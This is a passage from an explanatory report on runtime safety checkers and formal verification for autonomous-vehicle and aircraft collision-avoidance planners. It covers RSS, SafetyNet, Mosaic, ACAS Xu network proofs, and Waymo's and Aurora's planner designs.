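With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b_min at 4 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s², the follower covers 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 metres while braking. The car ahead stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 40 metres, or two seconds at that speed.

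Under RSS, when the gap becomes too short, the follower has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The gap was safe until that moment, so the follower will stop in time, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified this rule and a separate one for cars driving towards each other. The proof assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses.

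The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Follower's minimum braking (m/s²) | Maximum braking of the car ahead (m/s²) | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32 m |
| 4 | 8 | 40 m |
| 4 | 10 | 45 m |
| 4 | Unlimited | 65 m |
| 6 | 8 | 22 m |
| 8 | 8 | 13 m |

If the car ahead is assumed to have unlimited braking, the rule requires the same following distance as if that car were already standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the braking values. The follower's own braking matters even more. Suppose engineers set b_min to 6 m/s² and the car keeps the resulting 22 metres, but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at about 44 km/h, even though the checker worked as specified.

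A checker with these values would also interfere with some readable planners. With the settings from the earlier example and a target speed of 30 m/s, the Intelligent Driver Model would follow at about 36 metres when both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, so a checker requiring 40 metres would keep making it brake.

RSS aims for the car never to cause a crash and to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not promise that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other vehicles from driving into it.

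### Reachable sets, barrier functions and predictive filters

Other checkers use more general calculations. Three common ones differ as follows:

| Method | Takes in | Computes | Guarantees, if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability check | A proposed trajectory, the state of nearby road users and limits on their motion | Every position each road user could occupy at each moment | The car avoids every movement within those limits |
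| Control barrier function | The current state, a proposed control and a formula for the safety margin | The closest control that does not use up the margin too quickly | The margin never falls below zero |
| Predictive safety filter | The current state, a proposed control, a model of the car and a set of safe final states | A backup trajectory that ends in a safe state | A checked backup is always available |

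A reachability check considers all the positions another road user could reach, instead of a single forecast. Suppose a cyclist rides at 5 m/s and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² or brake at up to 3 m/s². A constant-speed forecast puts the cyclist 15 metres ahead after three seconds, while the reachable set runs from about 4 to 19.5 metres. After six seconds, the set runs from about 4 to 48 metres. Because these sets grow so quickly, a checker that looked far ahead would reject nearly every plan in traffic. Checkers therefore usually verify a short stretch of the planned trajectory followed by a stop.

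A control barrier function can adjust the planner's command gradually. For the stationary van, the safety margin h can be the distance s minus the braking distance v²/(2b). The filter requires that h shrink no faster than γh per second, where γ is a constant that engineers choose. The allowed acceleration is then

    acceleration ≤ b × (γh/v − 1)

With v at 10 m/s, b at 5 m/s² and γ at 1 per second, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate when the van is 20 metres away. At 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 metres at the full 5 m/s². If the planner already brakes hard enough, the filter changes nothing. It is difficult to find a formula for h that works with real steering, tyres and several moving road users, and that never requires more braking than the car can produce.

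A predictive safety filter simulates the car carrying out the planner's next command and then switching to a backup plan. It allows the command only if the backup plan ends in a safe state, such as stopped in a safe place. Some versions reject an unacceptable command, and others search for the closest acceptable one. If the filter finds no acceptable command, the car follows the last backup plan that passed the check.

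Storing that backup means engineers do not have to trust whatever generated it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, used this idea to run checks during operation instead of verifying the backup controller in advance. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

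### SafetyNet in San Francisco

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early road test of a learned planner with a fairly simple checker. The team trained the planner for Woven Planet, a Toyota company, by imitation on 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. Hand-written code rejects any trajectory that exceeds limits on steering or acceleration, breaks certain traffic rules, or comes too close to another road user's predicted position. The traffic rules cover stop signs, red lights, right of way and the edge of the drivable surface.

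After a rejection, the code generates alternatives that follow the lane while holding a speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It puts them through the same checks and selects the one closest to the network's original trajectory. In simulation, this had the following effects:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With checks and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
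| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions also stayed close to zero when the network had trained on far less data, which supports the idea that safety can depend mainly on the checker. But 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is still one every 217 miles, counting any approach within 5 centimetres as a collision.

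The system then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers supervising, and the fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. At the collision rate in simulation, the system would have 0.7 collisions on average over 150 miles, so the test was too short to show how often it would crash. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) reports that the learned planner became the default on the company's test vehicles in San Francisco and Palo Alto.

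Vitelli and colleagues also describe a failure in simulation. The network had brought the car close to the line between its lane and oncoming traffic, which the checker allowed because it had no minimum distance to lane boundaries. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance from it.

### Mosaic's shared verifier

In Mosaic, the hybrid of PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* described earlier, Le Large and colleagues replaced the planners' own emergency checks, which worked only below 5 m/s, with one verifier that checks both planners' proposals at any speed. It assumes that other road users keep their current speed and direction, and rejects any proposal that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds.

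A scorer then compares the remaining proposals. It evaluates them further ahead than the verifier does and also checks whether the car would leave the road or drive against traffic. If the verifier rejects both proposals, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², about twice as hard as the original planners' emergency brake. This happened in only 197 of 166,806 steps, because one planner usually had an acceptable trajectory when the other did not.

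Le Large and colleagues tested the parts separately on Val14 with reactive traffic:

| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, with its original check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive*, with its original check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared verifier | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
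| FlowDrive* with the shared verifier | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Mosaic (both planners and the verifier) | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

The stricter check and the stronger brake reduced collisions from 25 to 16. Adding the second planner improved the score but not the number of collisions, since either planner alone had about as many behind the same verifier.

Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. In five, the car started in or just before an unavoidable crash. In another five, the recording contained false or unstable detections that the simulator treated as real. Two were the other vehicle's fault, and the last four came from the constant-speed forecast and perception noise. They conclude that no planner could have avoided the first ten. If so, the verifier cut avoidable collisions from about 15 to 6.

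Mosaic scored 95.6 on Val14 with non-reactive traffic. On interPlan's unusual scenes it scored 54.1, compared with 44.1 for FlowDrive* and 42.7 for PDM-Closed behind the same verifier. In scenes with crashed cars blocking the road, both planners scored zero alone, but Mosaic scored 29.8 by choosing between them at each step. RAD, an extended rule-based planner, scored higher on interPlan, with 72 in its developers' tests. A checker can reject bad trajectories, but the car makes no progress unless one of the planners proposes a good one.

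### Errors in perception

The checkers in SafetyNet and Mosaic use the same description of the scene as the planners. If perception misses a van, the planner can choose a trajectory that hits it, and the checker will accept that trajectory.

Perception Simplex, a design that Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) extend in *Synergistic Simplex*, gives the checker its own obstacle detector. The detector applies a conventional geometric algorithm to lidar measurements and does not try to identify objects. Its developers derived how tall an object must be, at each distance, for the algorithm to be certain to detect it, and used this to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the checker stops the car.

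The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are standing still or moving away. Perception Simplex also brakes for obstacles anywhere in its field of view, including neighbouring lanes. Bansal and colleagues reduce this braking by letting the checker use the learned system's lane detection. They show that a checker may use a learned output that is independent of the output it checks, but not one that the checked output depends on, because a single error could then affect both the checker and the output it checks. In their example, however, lane and obstacle detection come from the same end-to-end model, so an error in shared layers could affect both.

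The Tempe crash illustrates the trade-off. A detector that ignored object types would not have lost the pedestrian's history when her classification changed. Perception Simplex might have braked for her while she was still in the next lane, although its guarantee would not have covered someone walking across the road. The version with lane detection would only have released the throttle then, and would have started braking when she entered the car's lane, probably too late.

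### Wrong assumptions and needless braking

Every guarantee in this section depends on assumptions about how other people will move. A checker that allows for too few possible movements accepts dangerous trajectories, as Mosaic's sometimes did with its constant-speed forecast, but the car barely moves if the checker allows for too many.

Better software cannot always remove this conflict. Suppose the van hides a gap from which a pedestrian might step, and the sensor readings are the same whether or not anyone is there. A checker that lets the car pass at normal speed 90% of the time when the gap is empty will also let it pass 90% of the time when it is occupied. Wan and colleagues prove a general form of this limit:

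    α + β + δ ≥ 1

The error rates of a safety check that relies on sensor readings satisfy α + β ≥ 1 − δ, where α is the risk of accepting an unsafe movement, β is the risk of refusing a safe, useful one, and δ measures how different the sensor readings are in the safe and unsafe situations, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.6, α is at least 0.3. To reduce both risks, engineers have to increase δ, perhaps with a better-placed sensor or by making the car edge forward until its sensors have a view into a hidden gap.

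A checker that examines ten trajectories a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Even if it wrongly rejects only one in 100,000, the car brakes for no reason about once every three hours, and a driver behind may not expect it. Uber delayed emergency braking in its test cars because of concern about false alarms. The F-16 system's developers ranked their requirements, with doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

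Measuring a checker's false alarms is difficult because an intervention changes what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) counts an intervention as correct only if continuing with the planner's proposal would have broken the safety condition. Once a car on the road has braked, nobody can observe what the proposal would have led to. In simulation, researchers can record a run without the checker and then replay it with the checker on.

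### Dangerous stops and missing rules

A warehouse robot can often respond to a fault by stopping. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that driverless cars have to keep operating after a fault, so they violate the standard's tacit assumption that switching off a faulty function leaves the vehicle safe. A car that stops on a level crossing or just beyond a bend on a motorway creates a new hazard. Mosaic's emergency stop bypasses the verifier, and braking in a straight line could take the car out of its lane on a curve.

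A more elaborate fallback can also cause harm, as when Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it while pulling over. A checker would have prevented this only if it had a rule against driving with a person under the vehicle and a sensor that could detect her.

Engineers can develop a checker to level D and leave out a rule the car needs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car can meet every functional safety requirement and still crash because its driving logic is bad. SafetyNet had no rule about lane boundaries, and Mosaic's verifier does not reject a trajectory for driving against traffic. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most checkers focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible. A car can pass all of those checks while heading into a restricted area or towards a destination it lacks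 the energy to reach.

### When a checker becomes a second planner

Fixing these failures makes the checker larger. It needs its own perception to avoid sharing the planner's errors, and more detailed forecasts to avoid braking needlessly. It also needs alternatives to stopping, and traffic rules with their exceptions. RSS already includes a rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. To enforce this rule, the checker has to search for an evasive manoeuvre, which is a planning problem. SafetyNet's fallback generates, checks and ranks lane-following trajectories, much like the lattice planners described earlier.

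*Certified Control* (2021) accepts that a monitor may be an entire controller, but the trusted code stays small only if that controller is simpler than the main one. A fallback can be simpler because it only has to find one safe movement, not choose a good lane for the next turn, merge smoothly into heavy traffic or reach the destination. The design by Mehmood and colleagues reduces the trusted code further by letting any planner, including a learned one, propose the fallback. Engineers then have to trust only the estimate of the car's surroundings, the assumptions about other road users, the check and the mechanism that carries out the stored trajectory.

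In these designs, engineers have a strong reason to write the checker by hand, but a much weaker reason to do the same for the main planner. This distinction starts to disappear if the fallback drives often. A fallback that takes over for a few seconds a month can be crude if it is safe, but SafetyNet's was in control for nearly five minutes of every hour in San Francisco, so it had to handle ordinary traffic as well as emergencies.

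## Mathematical proofs about neural network planners

A runtime checker lets engineers use an unverified planner, but for some small networks they can also prove that the planner's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated region. For the stopped van, the region might be all gaps below 10 metres and all speeds from 5 to 15 m/s, and the property might be that the network never commands acceleration. The proof covers every combination of gap and speed in that region, while testing covers only some of them, and nobody has to understand the network's weights.

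### Bounding a network with two ReLUs

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Suppose a toy planner uses two of them to set a target speed from the gap ahead:

    h1 = ReLU(x)
    h2 = ReLU(x − 1)
    y = h1 − h2

Here x is the gap in tens of metres and y is the target speed in tens of metres per second. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 (15 m/s) for any x from 0 to 2 (gaps up to 20 metres).

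The simplest method tracks intervals. Over this region, h1 lies between 0 and 2, and h2 between 0 and 1. The largest h1 minus the smallest h2 is 2, which is above 1.5, so the proof fails. The bound is loose because it combines h1 at 20 metres with h2 at 10 metres or less, and no single gap produces both values.

Splitting the region tightens the bound:

| Range of x | h1 | h2 | Upper bound on y |
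|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 |

The three pieces cover the whole region and none of the bounds exceeds 1.5, so the property holds. But the number of pieces to check grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each of five inputs into 100 slices produces ten billion pieces.

The engineer can split on the ReLUs instead. When x is below 1, the second ReLU outputs zero and y = x. When x is above 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The network is linear in each case, and its true maximum is 1. But a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2^300 cases.

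Sometimes no splitting is necessary. Since h2 is always at least x − 1, y is at most x − (x − 1), which is 1. The best current tools use linear bounds like this one and split only where the bounds are too loose.

### How an optimizer computed ACAS X

Much of the research on verifying neural networks uses an example from aviation. Large airliners must carry a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and advises a manoeuvre. The older system, TCAS, uses hand-written logic. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), engineers had built up this logic over many years, and the justification for some of its rules had been lost. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) credits TCAS with substantially reducing the risk of collisions but describes its logic as difficult to modify.

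For its successor, ACAS X, people wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move and assigned costs to collisions and alerts. An optimizer then computed a table with a score for every advisory in every situation, using

    cost of an advisory = immediate cost + average of the lowest costs in the possible next situations

The average weights each possible situation by its probability. The optimizer starts from situations whose penalty is known, such as a collision, and works backwards in time. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 1 point for a turn advisory. If staying on course leads to a collision 0.1% of the time and turning leads to one 0.02% of the time, the average penalty is 10 points for staying and 1 + 2 = 3 for turning, so the system advises a turn. If the risks are only 0.005% and 0.001%, the averages are 0.5 for staying and 1.1 for turning, so the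 system issues no advisory.

MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, misleadingly describes this optimization as machine learning. The optimizer solved a model that people had written, rather than imitating recorded pilots or learning by trial and error. But nobody wrote the resulting decisions, and an assessor could not judge millions of table entries by reading them.

Developers instead tested the table in billions of hours of simulated flight, according to MGHPCC. Other researchers analysed the table mathematically, looking for situations from which a collision could not occur. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe finished the performance standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in September 2018, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, put a matching technical standard order into effect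 in February 2020 and stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II equipment in March 2022. ACAS Xa became part of international aviation standards in November 2022, gained approval for European airspace in March 2025, and is now replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft.

Regulators have therefore approved safety-critical decision logic that no person wrote. This is evidence against the claim that only hand-engineered logic can be certified. ACAS X is an easier case than a car, though, because it chooses from a short list of advisories and people can still read the model and penalties used to compute its table.

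### Forty-five networks and ten properties

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, has its own standard, DO-386, published in 2020. Its table of horizontal manoeuvres takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, therefore proposed compressing the table, and researchers trained a neural network to reproduce its scores. To make each lookup faster, they later replaced that network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds), has 300 ReLUs, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Together the networks need less than 3 MB, and *Deep Neural Network Compression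 for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that they performed as well as the table in simulation.

These networks were research prototypes, and the approvals of ACAS X do not cover them. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017) that these tests can't rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points. Their tool, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a property, and the property holds if the tool shows that no such input exists. During the search, it lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily disagree, repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when repeated repairs fail.

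Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Required output | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
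| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation, after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total. The violation was a real disagreement between the network and the table. It had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

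Another property, which failed on 35 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. The researchers decided that the failure was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The proof tool had exposed a problem with the requirement, and people had to decide whether to change the requirement or the network.

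### Collisions despite the proofs

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories, and the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole loop of networks and aircraft in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the networks on every input without analysing the weights. They started from every situation in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the positions from which the networks would have issued the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, the distance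 at which an encounter begins.

Some of these paths led back to the start of an encounter. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also allowed a collision. They found these collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe.

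Some newer work still uses the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design in which a verifier divides the inputs into boxes and checks whether the network's advisories match the table's in each. The aircraft carries extracts from the table alongside the network. In an earlier study of this design, the networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time and the extracts took up less than 200 kB, but the networks took up at least 122 MB. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes how to store the table without a network, as a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, and proposes a way to verify the graph.

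### What verification tools could prove in 2026

Verification tools have become much faster since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds each, including the five in the table above that Reluplex could not finish. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered most of them in under three seconds. Its results on other tests varied:

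| Networks | Property | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | Stability | 80 of 80 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 of 18 |
| Small object detector | Still detects the object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 |
| Vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
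| Road-sign classifiers | Same label after small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |

A query counts as settled if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The tools settled 36 queries about road signs, all by finding counterexamples.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on the type of arithmetic it uses and the size of the input region, as well as its number of parameters. This is why the tiny transformers were harder to verify than a classifier about 2,000 times larger. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers on other tests.

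Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the results are still limited. One such image classifier labelled 57% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of all test images that the label would stay correct under small pixel changes.

The verification tools are also software and can be wrong. The fourth-placed tool received 94 penalties, while the runner-up, which Claude Code largely wrote in two months, received none. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on a computer that rounds. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 queries, the winner reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the winner must have contradicted each of the other two on at least one query, yet no tool received a penalty. The competition's rules allow this when a counterexample violates the property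 only within a rounding tolerance. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

### Proofs about a controller in motion

Some of the competition's benchmarks cover the movement that follows a network's decision. For the drone benchmark, researchers trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state, such as a particular position and speed. If that number always falls as the drone moves, the drone must settle at its target. The verifier therefore only has to check one step from every state in the region, rather than every possible flight. The α,β-CROWN tool proved 68 of the 80 queries and found counterexamples to the other 12.

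Another benchmark uses safety certificates, which are networks that mark a set of safe states the controller should never leave. They work much like the control barrier functions in the previous section. Three tools settled all 12 queries, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

The certificates cover small control tasks with two to six state variables, and the drone task has six. A car that tracks the position, speed and heading of ten other road users needs 40 variables for them alone. The drone proof also uses a small network trained to approximate the drone's physics. The proof therefore applies to the approximation, and engineers need separate evidence that a real drone moves the same way.

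### Turning a network into a decision tree

Another option is to replace the network with something easier to verify. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a network. In a decision tree, the results of a series of tests, such as whether the gap is below 20 metres, determine the action.

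VIPER builds on DAgger, the imitation method described earlier, with the network as the expert and the tree as the learner. It also weights each state by the network's estimate of the difference in value between the best and worst actions. If pulling out in front of a cyclist is worth 0 and waiting is worth 10, that state gets a weight of 10. A state on an empty road, where the choice changes the value by only 0.1, gets a weight of 0.1, so the dangerous state appears in the training data 100 times as often.

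The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and matched the networks' perfect scores on the video game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree for the simplified game never loses. They expressed the tree and the movement of the ball as linear inequalities and used a solver to search for any starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would fail to return there within 40 steps. The solver found one, but the proof succeeded after they made the paddle slightly longer.

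VIPER lost no performance on these tasks, but driving would probably be harder for a tree. For example, a network might brake whenever the gap is shorter than the distance the car covers in two seconds. A tree that tests one variable at a time has to approximate this sloping boundary with steps. With ten steps between 0 and 30 m/s, the gap at which it brakes can be wrong by 3 metres even if the steps are placed optimally. More steps reduce the error but make the tree larger. VIPER also requires a fixed list of actions, so it cannot directly output an arbitrary steering angle.

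Later researchers criticised the size of the trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a computer can always trace the path to a decision, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided. A tree can be easy to verify and still too large to understand. The trees also need inputs such as the ball's position. If the system uses a camera, a trained network usually has to extract these inputs from the images, and the proof about the tree does not cover that network.

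### Requirements that nobody can write down

An engineer can state "brake if the gap is below 10 metres" as an inequality, but "detect every pedestrian" has no such definition for a camera image. Writing one would require a formula that identifies every combination of pixel values showing a pedestrian, in any clothing, pose or light, and that formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

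Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The most common is that a network's output stays the same when each pixel of a particular image changes slightly. For the transformers in the competition, each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for most people to notice. Such a proof could show that a network would still detect a pedestrian in one photograph after slight noise was added, but it would not cover the woman pushing a bicycle at night in Tempe unless the test set contained an almost identical image.

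Other benchmarks use changes that could happen physically. One tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves, though only by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another, for a taxiing aircraft, connects a network that generates runway images to the network that steers. The verifier can then consider a range of positions and headings, with two more numbers for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 of its queries. The results cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a wet runway at night if the generator never produces one.

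A proof about a planner that receives a list of objects doesn't need to define a pedestrian in pixels, but it assumes that the list is correct. It also depends on a model of how other people and vehicles move. Bak and Tran's analysis, for example, assumed that the intruder aircraft flew straight.

### Hand-written planners are seldom fully proved

Proving properties of hand-written planners can be hard too. An engineer can easily prove that PDM-Closed never plans a path more than a metre from the centre line, because that limit is written into the code. Proving that the planner avoids collisions is much harder, because the proof requires a model of the car, its controller and everyone else on the road. The proof that the Intelligent Driver Model is collision-free assumes that the car can brake as hard as the model's equation specifies.

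Trajectory optimization adds further difficulties. Shen and colleagues describe how a planner that uses it can get stuck in a solution that no small change improves, leaving the robot safe but unable to move on. The optimizer may also run out of time before it finds a trajectory that satisfies its constraints, or rounding may change which solution it reaches. A full proof would have to cover all these cases for every scene the car might meet. A small ReLU network is easier to analyse in this respect because it performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions every time and has no search that could stop too early.

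## What fielded systems use

Waymo's robotaxis, Aurora's trucks and Tesla's cars all use learned planners for ordinary driving, but the companies disagree about how much hand-written code to keep around them. Outsiders know these designs mainly from the companies' posts, safety reports and talks, which are fairly good sources on how engineers intend a system to work but poor evidence of how well it performs.

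It also matters whether a person is supervising. The industry uses levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system needs no driver within its operational design domain. According to NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system can return control to the driver when something fails, while a Level 3 or 4 system must keep operating safely until it reaches a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

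### Waymo's foundation model

Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4 and had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the large model they use. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory.

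Waymo's example of an unusual scene is a burning vehicle with clear lanes beside it. The car appears to have room to drive past, but Waymo's vision-language model can signal that it should turn around or take another route. Waymo uses the model only for hints because it found the model too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging positions.

Waymo trains these parts together, so a bad trajectory leads to corrections in the encoders as well as the decoder. The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes, and road layout elements in structured form. The embeddings might carry information about the stopped van's hazard lights, while the structured output gives its position, which software can compare with the planned trajectory.

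Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that this structure helps with validation. Engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the sensor fusion encoder found all of it, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only steering. As with UniAD, though, a correct box around the van does not show that the decoder used it well.

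Waymo's full model is too large to run in a car, so the company trains smaller "student" models to copy it. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the student model, which may not copy the full model perfectly in rare scenes.

### Waymo's validation layer

In Waymo's cars, a separate layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

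The check is therefore no longer purely hand-written. People can write a braking limit as a formula, but a rule about giving way to a cyclist also requires predicting where the cyclist is going, and a trained network may make that prediction. Waymo's post does not specify which parts of the layer are learned. This matters because engineers need evidence of how often a learned checker accepts unsafe trajectories and rejects safe ones, in addition to verifying any readable code.

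Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, but the world decoder also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, one error in the decoder could produce both a dangerous trajectory and a signal that it is safe.

During development, Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to find bad driving in simulation and on the road, and argues that without one the driver would risk "grading its own homework". However, the Critic comes from the same foundation model as the driver, so the two may share weaknesses. Waymo also uses human judgement and other evaluation methods before it releases software, which should catch some of what the Critic misses.

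Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

Evidence from outside Waymo is mostly about how its cars behave. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway while a crew cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars until officers moved their vehicles to block it. Such an opening can be wide enough for the manoeuvre to pass a collision check, so a checker would need to recognise the police action to reject it. The report does not establish which part of Waymo's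 software was at fault.

BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* covers workplace injury records that the news site TechCrunch examined. A contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after unexplained braking, and in at least two other cases the car braked hard for no clear reason. A false alarm in perception, the planner or the validation layer could cause such braking. Waymo responded that safety was its priority and that its test drivers had covered tens of millions of miles.

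### Aurora's proposer and ranker

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, argues against both purely hand-engineered and purely learned planners. His example against the first is a truck changing lanes on a freeway. The rule is simple if the next lane is empty. But suppose the truck's exit is approaching and the only gap would put it a little too close to the driver behind, who slows slightly, perhaps to make room. Urmson holds that no simple set of logical statements gives the right answer there. His claim that a logic-based approach is "bound to fail" is too strong, since the rule-based planner RAD improved a lot on nuPlan's hard scenarios by adding lane changes. However, nuPlan's simulated drivers do not make room in such subtle ways, so RAD's scores do not settle the question for real traffic.

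Human drivers often roll through stop signs, and a network trained only to imitate them will learn to do the same. Developers then add code to make the car stop, and more code for the next bad habit. Urmson predicts that these patches will become impossible to maintain unless developers plan for written rules from the start.

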